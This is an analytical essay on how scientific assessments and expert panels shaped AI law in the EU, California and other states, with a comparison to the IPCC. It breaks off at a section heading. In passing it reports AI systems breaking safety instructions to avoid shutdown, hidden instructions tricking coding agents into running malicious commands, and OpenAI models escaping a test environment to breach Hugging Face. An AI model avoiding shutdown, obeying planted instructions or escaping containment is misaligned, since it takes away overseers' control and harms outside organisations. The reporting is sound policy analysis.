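The Report's central idea for policymakers is the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change from month to month, but researchers need time to learn how the changes affect society, and legislatures often need years to pass a law. Rules adopted too early may be useless or harmful, and hard to remove. Waiting may be easier for officials to defend, but it leaves people exposed to AI's risks.

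Both sides of the dilemma have real examples. Several early rules, including the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order, covered models based on how much computation was used to train them. Developers then found ways to improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer questions, which may make training thresholds less useful. A legislature that had written such a threshold into a permanent statute might now be stuck with it.

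Some evidence, however, appears only once people are using a system. Researchers found that training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models, so a regulator relying on those scores would have missed the problem.

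The dilemma leaves open whether a government should risk acting too early or too late, and the answer depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in a day, but nobody can take back an open-weight model or an engineered pathogen once it is released. This favors acting early with measures that are cheap and reversible. It is a much weaker argument for banning the development of a technology, which could forgo large benefits for years. Prior beliefs also matter. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible will see almost no risk in waiting for evidence of it, and so no dilemma on that subject. The dilemma is most persuasive to people who already take the danger seriously.

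A government that waits for evidence is also assuming that the evidence will accumulate on its own. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Developers keep information about their training data and internal tests to themselves, and competition discourages them from doing safety research that would delay a release.

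### Evidence as a reason for delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) bases its argument on this last point. The paper responds to a series of appeals for "evidence-based" AI policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Bommasani and 16 co-authors had written that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard can prevent people from ever collecting it.

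They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, beginning with what companies disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Harms that are easy to measure also get more attention than subtle ones, and familiar harms more than new ones. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount warnings about the tenth.

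The paper also points to industries that used calls for more research to delay regulation. It prints three similar quotations without their sources and invites the reader to guess them. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing the California bill. The paper also found that five of the 17 people who wrote Bommasani's article had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. The article's authors later added a note saying that some affiliations were missing, but did not list them.

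The historical comparison with tobacco is weaker than it seems. By 1965 large studies had already tied smoking to lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence that existed. But the evidence for loss of control is thin, as the Report concedes. Lobbyists can make the same argument as honest skeptics, and their motives do not make the skeptics wrong.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument, one that does not depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a rule meant to produce evidence. If officials say they know too little about AI risks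 to regulate, that is a reason to require companies to report those risks.

The paper lists 15 measures of this kind, such as registering frontier models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

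Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and leads to stricter rules later. The paper argues that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers. This seems right for a company with thousands of staff, but less so for a start-up. A more serious problem is that somebody in government has to understand the reports. The UN panel later found that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

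### What governments have done with the Report

Ministers have welcomed the Report. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called it an "essential tool" in a foreword to the 2026 edition. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and information technology minister, wrote that it would help countries shape their strategies. Neither credited the 2025 edition with a particular law or decision.

Other scientists have made the clearest documented use of the Report. The UN panel cites it for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe a July 2026 meeting of officials and experts, held under rules that keep speakers anonymous. Some participants thought the two assessments had helped international meetings converge on a common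 list of risks. Such a list is useful and may in time shape laws, but on the steps of government response it counts as public words.

The Report's influence on law is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States began to introduce measures that generate evidence about AI, including transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These would fill some of the gaps that the Report identifies. But they present the measures as developments in the field and do not claim them as results of their work, and the EU had passed its AI Act before the first full edition came out. The Report may also influence rules through the people involved in it, without being cited. Bengio, for example, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

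The New Delhi summit was an obvious opportunity for the Report to influence governments. It opened about two weeks after the 2026 edition appeared, and the organizers planned to showcase the findings there. The Report had described safety tests that were becoming less reliable and company commitments that were mostly voluntary. But delegates concentrated on access to AI and its use in development. Their declaration, which the United States and China endorsed, called for trustworthy AI but created no binding duties and relied on more voluntary initiatives.

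Vaishnaw's foreword had already hinted at this outcome. He endorsed testing for dangerous capabilities, then tied safety, for India and other developing countries, to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. These are reasonable priorities for a country that builds few frontier models, and nothing in the Report contradicts them. The ban on recommendations is a drawback here, because a government can praise the Report and carry on as before without having rejected any of it.

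### A panel for every country

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on August 26, 2025, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information center. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

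| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Experts | Independent writers, with advisers whom governments nominate | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
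| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| United States | No nominee among the advisers | Voted against the appointments, though two Americans are members |

In February 2026, the United States asked for a vote on the panel's appointment, which might otherwise have gone through without one. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organization not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. The vote gave the panel a broad mandate,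 but without the support of the government with the most power over frontier developers.

Other countries had narrower worries. Ukraine said it abstained because the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core task. Governments that want a trusted scientific body may still disagree about what it should study.

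### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It covers far more topics than the February assessment, from crop forecasts to children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. It omits military uses because the General Assembly's resolution excludes them.

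The central warning on the page introducing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Panel members were especially concerned about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They wrote that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that cases of agents breaking them were accumulating. In laboratory tests, systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In other tests, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and up to 84% of attempts tricked the agents into running malicious commands.

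The International AI Safety Report, published in February, cited research finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five months later, the United Nations panel reproduced a newer analysis in which the doubling time had fallen to 4.6 months since October 2024. The panel also noted that AI was reportedly writing 75% of developers' new code and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further.

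The panel also acknowledged that it could not say how much AI raises the risk that terrorists or other private groups will cause a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but found little evidence about whether they work. That lack of evidence matters to any government that accepts the warning and wants to know what to do next.

Agreement between the panel and the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be. Bengio leads both, two of the panel's members were senior advisers to the Report, and the panel relies on the Report as a source. Bengio has also signed several public appeals for action on AI, including the extinction statement, so anyone who distrusts those appeals has reason to scrutinize the assessments. The range of views among the other authors is the best protection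 against bias.

### "Do not wait"

The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. But Guterres urged governments to act. At the launch, he told them "Do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). His second remark was an attempt to use the panel's document to make inaction embarrassing, as a disaster would.

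Governments could respond at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's representative said a credible and independent scientific baseline was needed. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who emphasized adoption and economic growth.

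The organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments see AI mainly as something they lack, and a report about its dangers does not change that. The panel's own findings partly support their view. It found that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, and a country with almost none has little influence over how frontier models behave.

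The Geneva meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, which listed themes such as closing the gap between countries, protecting children and cooperating internationally. Some participants in the later expert discussion saw progress, because the panel had widened the UN's conversation from capacity to safety and security. Others found the talks abstract. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, after which the dialogue has no mandate to continue, although the panel's members will serve until 2029. The dialogue began five days after the 58-page report came out and was never likely to produce rules, so the lack of them is weak evidence that the science failed to persuade. Still, near-universal attendance and a clear warning were not enough to produce quick commitments.

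### Evidence that stays inside the companies

The International AI Safety Report mainly synthesizes existing research, and the General Assembly asked the UN panel to do the same. Neither mandate includes the power to inspect a model or demand a company's records. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell, so the most dangerous model at a given time may be one that neither group can examine.

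Companies review drafts of the Report, and their staff could correct statements that internal results have made out of date. But they have no duty to do so, and they have commercial reasons to keep those results secret. The UN panel described a similar problem for governments, whose experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. Developers also largely design the tests. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess by established standards.

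Even a company willing to be evaluated may give outsiders too little access for a proper check. One promising technique trains a second program to predict from a model's internal activity whether, for example, the model is being honest. Outside evaluators cannot use this technique if they can only chat with the model.

The panel could discuss Anthropic's Mythos model in July because Anthropic had published technical documents about it in April. If the company had published nothing, the panel would have had nothing to cite. The February edition of the Report could not have covered those documents, since its evidence stopped before December 2025. A scientific assessment can explain a capability disclosure and put it in context, but it is unlikely to reveal a capability first.

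These scientists, like the public, therefore cannot see a failure that a company keeps to itself. Some of the measures that Casper and colleagues list address this problem. Their registration rule would cover frontier models whether or not the developer released them, and whistleblower protection would help employees report what the company had not. Scientists cannot impose either measure, so the evidence that future assessments can draw on depends on legislators acting before that evidence is available.

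## Laws passed before any serious incident: the European Union and California

The European Union and California both passed laws on frontier AI before a frontier model had caused any serious accident. These laws are the strongest evidence that governments can bind AI developers without such an accident. They also give officials access to some of the records that scientific panels cannot demand. Independent experts had a documented role in shaping both sets of rules, but the duties they helped create mostly require developers to disclose information.

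### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for almost anything. ChatGPT appeared while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and in 2023 they hurried to add duties for these models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that national governments were reluctant from the outset to put obligations on the developers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal the next month, and the Act became law in 2024.

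Every provider of a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These heavier duties apply by default to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can also designate a smaller model as subject to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to a scientific panel, created by the Act, whose members can send a formal alert about a dangerous model below the computing threshold. An expert warning can therefore help bring a particular model under the heavier duties.

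The International AI Safety Report came too late to influence these duties. The pause letter appeared during the negotiations and may have helped. ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since an AI law that didn't address the best-known AI product would have looked out of date when it passed. Legislators were also already considering a bill, and amending it took less political effort than starting a new one.

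### The code of practice

Experts had more influence over the details. Legislators worded the heavier duties broadly and left the specifics to a code of practice. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply, and those that do not sign must show it in some other way. The working groups that drafted the code included Yoshua Bengio's, on technical risk mitigation, and one on transparency, of which Rishi Bommasani was vice chair.

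One of the fiercest arguments was over outside evaluation of models. The Act allows a company to evaluate its own models. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry objected that compulsory outside evaluators went beyond the Act. CSIS found that the final code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The requirement is still a real gain for the experts, because outside evaluation costs a developer more than publishing a document and the legislators had not required it.

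Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could fine providers only from August 2026. On that schedule, its power to fine was four months old in early December 2026, too new to show how companies would respond. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### SB 1047 and the scientists who disagreed

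California, home to most of the leading American developers, first considered a much stricter bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required outside audits, created a state board to oversee the rules, and required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

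Some of the field's best-known scientists thought the bill modest. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it had no licensing regime. Employees of leading AI companies signed a statement saying it was feasible to test powerful models for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

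Other experts and politicians opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, published a criticism of it, and Bengio (2024) replied in Fortune that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step". The technology trade association NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter objecting that the bill regulated the development of models rather than their misuse. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that substantial problems remained after late amendments. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and the governor had to decide whether to sign it with prominent scientists on both sides.

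Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected to the bill's design because it selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also insisted on scientific evidence, a demand that Casper and colleagues later responded to. By then the main parties in California accepted that the state should act before a disaster, and were arguing over how much to require and on what evidence.

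### The governor's experts

Newsom asked Li to lead a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The reviewers included Bengio and other supporters of stricter rules, although the choice of Li, a critic of the bill, might suggest that the governor wanted a particular answer. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments before it finished in June.

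The group argued that evidence includes prediction as well as observed harm. Its members wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They also cited historical cases, including oil companies that publicly emphasized uncertainty about global warming from the 1960s to the 1980s while they had research that predicted it fairly accurately. The group concluded that outsiders should have been checking the companies' risk assessments.

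Another of its cases is the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that spread to between 5% and 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had been warning about weak computer security since the 1970s, and the press covered the worm widely, but the warnings and the incident together did not produce structural reform. The student was convicted, but the weaknesses in the network remained and became steadily harder to fix as more people came to depend on it.

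The working group found new evidence in the companies' own publications. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May Anthropic introduced precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The group wrote that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown even since its March draft. This evidence depended on companies choosing to publish, and the group mainly recommended that governments require them to publish more. It took no position on any particular bill.

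### From the report to SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. An earlier version had passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0. The table compares the two bills with the working group's recommendations, which came between them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Expert report | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required, with redacted copies for the public | Publish safety practices and test results | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
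| Outside checks | Mandatory audits | Third-party assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Consider covering dangers that break no law | Covers catastrophic dangers, but only for employees who handle safety risks |
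| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No recommendation | No ban |
| Complete shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No recommendation | No requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offenses | No recommendation | $1 million per violation |

The full set of publication duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must also summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. The working group had called oversight of internal testing critical. Scientists and the public will not see these confidential summaries, but a state government will for the first time have some information about models that are not on sale.

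Of the binding AI laws discussed so far, California's cites expert warnings most clearly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says the bill attempts to implement the working group's recommendations, and it sets passages from the group's report beside the matching provisions. It also quotes the evidence dilemma from the 2025 International AI Safety Report and cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk as a sign of expert concern about loss of control. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) praise the working group's "sound principles" and connect its report to the catastrophic risks that the law addresses.

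California legislators did not follow the experts on every point. In September 2025, shortly before the final votes, they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030 and which the committee's staff considered in line with the working group's advice. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protection for contractors, such as outside testers. Finally, they limited some categories of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm. This change was partly consistent with the advice of the working group, which had recommended starting with a narrow definition of incidents to avoid too many trivial reports.

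The penalties show roughly how much lighter SB 53 is than SB 1047. The cheapest model covered by SB 1047 would have cost $100 million to train, and its developer could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first offense. Under SB 53, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of that revenue.

The lighter burden on developers probably mattered more in Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 than his complaint about smaller models. The bill kept the computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and added the revenue threshold, which exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a company's size because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. Business groups quoted that warning in their objections to the bill. Newsom signed it anyway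 and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, described it as a blueprint for other states.

### How much the report contributed

Much of SB 53 was already in Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, including safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster, so these ideas did not depend on the working group. The group's report helped to separate the parts that most people could accept from the parts that had defeated the first bill. It also gave the governor, who had demanded science-based rules, a scientific reason to sign SB 53.

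The strongest rival explanation is that the law largely matched what companies already did. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that it would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did. Developers therefore gave up little, though the law still matters because a company under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary practice much more easily than a legal duty. CSIS compared American bills and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while the modest ones close to industry practice had become law.

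Some of the same experts worked on AI policy in both Europe and California, so the two are not separate tests of expert influence. Bengio backed SB 1047 and began work on the European code shortly after the veto. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and a vice chair in Europe. Many of the same companies and campaign groups also took part in both processes. The agreement between Europe and California on safety frameworks and risk assessments may reflect good evidence, but it also reflects earlier discussions among a small circle of people.

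### New York, Illinois and a breach below the threshold

Two more states followed with similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and both states allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal law on the same subject could preempt, or override, all three state laws.

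Illinois required the independent audits that California had dropped. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts the audits will work well, because AI companies will pay the auditors, who will compete to be the least troublesome. The state has also given no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing standards. Even so, the law shows that a legislature could pass a more expensive requirement before any serious incident.

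The first serious test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds of all three state laws.

California's definitions suggest why. Under SB 53 a "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

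- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this leads to death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt in the July breach.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The breach was nowhere near that scale.
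- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models for a time, but without physical harm this is not enough.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior.

The last category comes closest. Its exclusion for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and was not trying to provoke an escape. But the models got out by exploiting software flaws, and a company could reasonably argue that this was not deception, or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

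An AI system attacked an outside organization without its developer's knowledge, and California's law, which is meant to inform officials about dangerous failures, may not have required the developer to report it. When an incident must be reported, the report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The European code seems better suited to an event like this because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

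### Did the laws limit development?

None of the three state laws prohibits developers from training or releasing a model because it is too dangerous. None of them includes the requirement to be able to shut a model down, which was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. California's closest thing to a limit is its requirement that large developers comply with their own safety frameworks. If a company's framework promises not to release a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

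Under this arrangement, the companies that promise the most face the most legal risk. Bullock points to xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns of existential risk. The company complies with the California law by publishing a cursory, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. A competitor with a detailed framework has given the state's attorney general many more commitments to enforce.

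European law is stricter. Providers of the most powerful models must reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The provider could still train the model and use it elsewhere. According to CSIS, legislators in Brussels never seriously considered a mandatory shutdown power, even when they wanted the strictest rules.

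California's working group did not ask for limits. The four professors who supported SB 1047 wanted a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and they persuaded the legislature but not the governor. So far, expert advice has been enough to pass rules about information, which many developers could accept, but not a limit that would have constrained them.

Rules about information could still lead to limits later if the information disclosed is alarming. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the July breach did not count as an incident, the first summary may contain very little.

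## The IPCC and climate policy

Expert advice on AI has had only a few years to affect policy. Climate scientists have advised governments through a standing body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988. Governments have signed three major climate treaties in that time, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990.

### How the panel writes a report

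Two UN agencies, one for weather and one for the environment, founded the IPCC, which now has 195 member governments, according to the IPCC (2024). Hundreds of unpaid scientists assess published research for the panel, which does none of its own. They work in three groups, which cover physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways to cut emissions. They may discuss the effects of a policy but may not tell governments what to do.

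Governments take part from the start, deciding whether to have a report, setting its timetable and approving its outline. Some have objected even to the words "fossil fuel" in an outline, De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval*, a chapter based partly on observing the panel's meetings from 2014 to 2022. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and a Bureau elected by the governments chooses among them. For the seventh assessment, now in progress, the Bureau picked 664 experts from 3,771 nominees (IPCC, 2025).

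Any interested expert can comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment again on the final summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the sixth assessment. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the panel later publishes the comments and answers, so outsiders can check why a claim changed.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales of fixed terms for describing uncertainty. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", is a judgment based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and should not be read as a probability. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The guidance encourages authors to report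 improbable outcomes that would do great damage. It also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them.

### Approval line by line

Each report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments must approve line by line. Delegates usually meet with the authors for a week and go through the draft on a screen. When a few delegations object to a sentence, they discuss it with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. A larger dispute goes to a "contact group", chaired jointly by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the full meeting and passes once nobody asks to speak. If no compromise works, governments can record the disagreement or delete the passage. They accept the long underlying chapters without debating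 each line, as the IPCC (2024) explains.

Authors have some power in these sessions, because changing a statement without their consent would bring the panel severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates agreed on a text the next day.

This work makes it hard for governments to dispute the findings later. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of its latest report. Campaigners have used this in court. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges took that figure from the low end of a range in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The Dutch government did not contest the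 science, so the main dispute was over its duty to its citizens.

Governments do not always support the reports they approve, however. After governments approved the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States formally stated that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

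Approval also makes the summaries less blunt. De Pryck describes two disputes from the fifth assessment, one over a graph of emissions by countries' income and the other over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Several governments did not want either in the summary, and frustrated authors said it had become a summary *by* policymakers. Both subjects bore on the negotiations for the Paris Agreement, which suggests that governments objected to them because they were relevant to policy. But most government comments make the text clearer, and a delegate who has to explain a sentence to a minister may notice vagueness that a specialist would miss.

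The IPCC process is slow even when it works, and it has barely worked since 2024. Governments have failed at six consecutive meetings to agree on when to publish the seventh assessment's three main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026). One group wants all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want some of them later.

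The case for delay has some merit, because the panel chose its authors only in August 2025 and the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, less than three years later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables under discussion. Under all four, only the report on physical science would appear before June 2028. The fastest would deliver the other two reports after the technical phase but before the stocktake's political conclusion at the end of that year.

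On December 4, 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which kept the panel running, but postponed a decision on the assessment timetable until March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, who called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" because work would continue "under very difficult conditions". The chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing in time for the stocktake depended on a decision by the end of 2026. A government that dislikes an assessment's likely conclusions can weaken it by withholding agreement on a date, without disputing any science.

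### Assessments, agreements and emissions

The table lists each assessment with the main policy event that followed. The last column gives global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in the year of that event. ECIU's *What is the IPCC?* describes how the assessments' wording on human influence became firmer up to 2014.

| Assessment | Main conclusion | What governments did next | Fossil CO<sub>2</sub>, billion tonnes |
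|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | CO<sub>2</sub> caused over half of the enhanced greenhouse effect | Framework convention, 1992, with a non-binding aim for rich countries | about 23 |
| Second, 1995 | "Discernible human influence" on climate | Kyoto Protocol, 1997, with binding targets for industrial countries | about 24 |
| Third, 2001 | Most recent warming "likely" due to people | Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States | about 30 |
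| Fourth, 2007 | "Very likely" | Copenhagen summit, 2009, failed to produce a treaty | about 32 |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | "Extremely likely" | Paris Agreement, 2015, with targets that each country sets for itself | 35–36 |
| Special report, 2018 | Holding warming to 1.5 °C requires net-zero CO<sub>2</sub> around 2050 | National net-zero targets, from 2019 | about 37 |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | Human influence "unequivocal" | Dubai summit, 2023, called for a transition away from fossil fuels | about 38 |

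The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Part of the fall is probably a short-term effect of the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are rising from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At this rate, it will take the world less than four years to use up the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C.

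Emissions might have risen faster without the treaties, so the last column doesn't prove that they did nothing. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Forty economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing, nearly twice as many as in the previous decade. The economists Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser estimated in 2020 that national climate laws had prevented about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1999 and 2016. That is roughly one year's emissions, a large saving but far too little to solve the problem.

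### Did the assessments cause the agreements?

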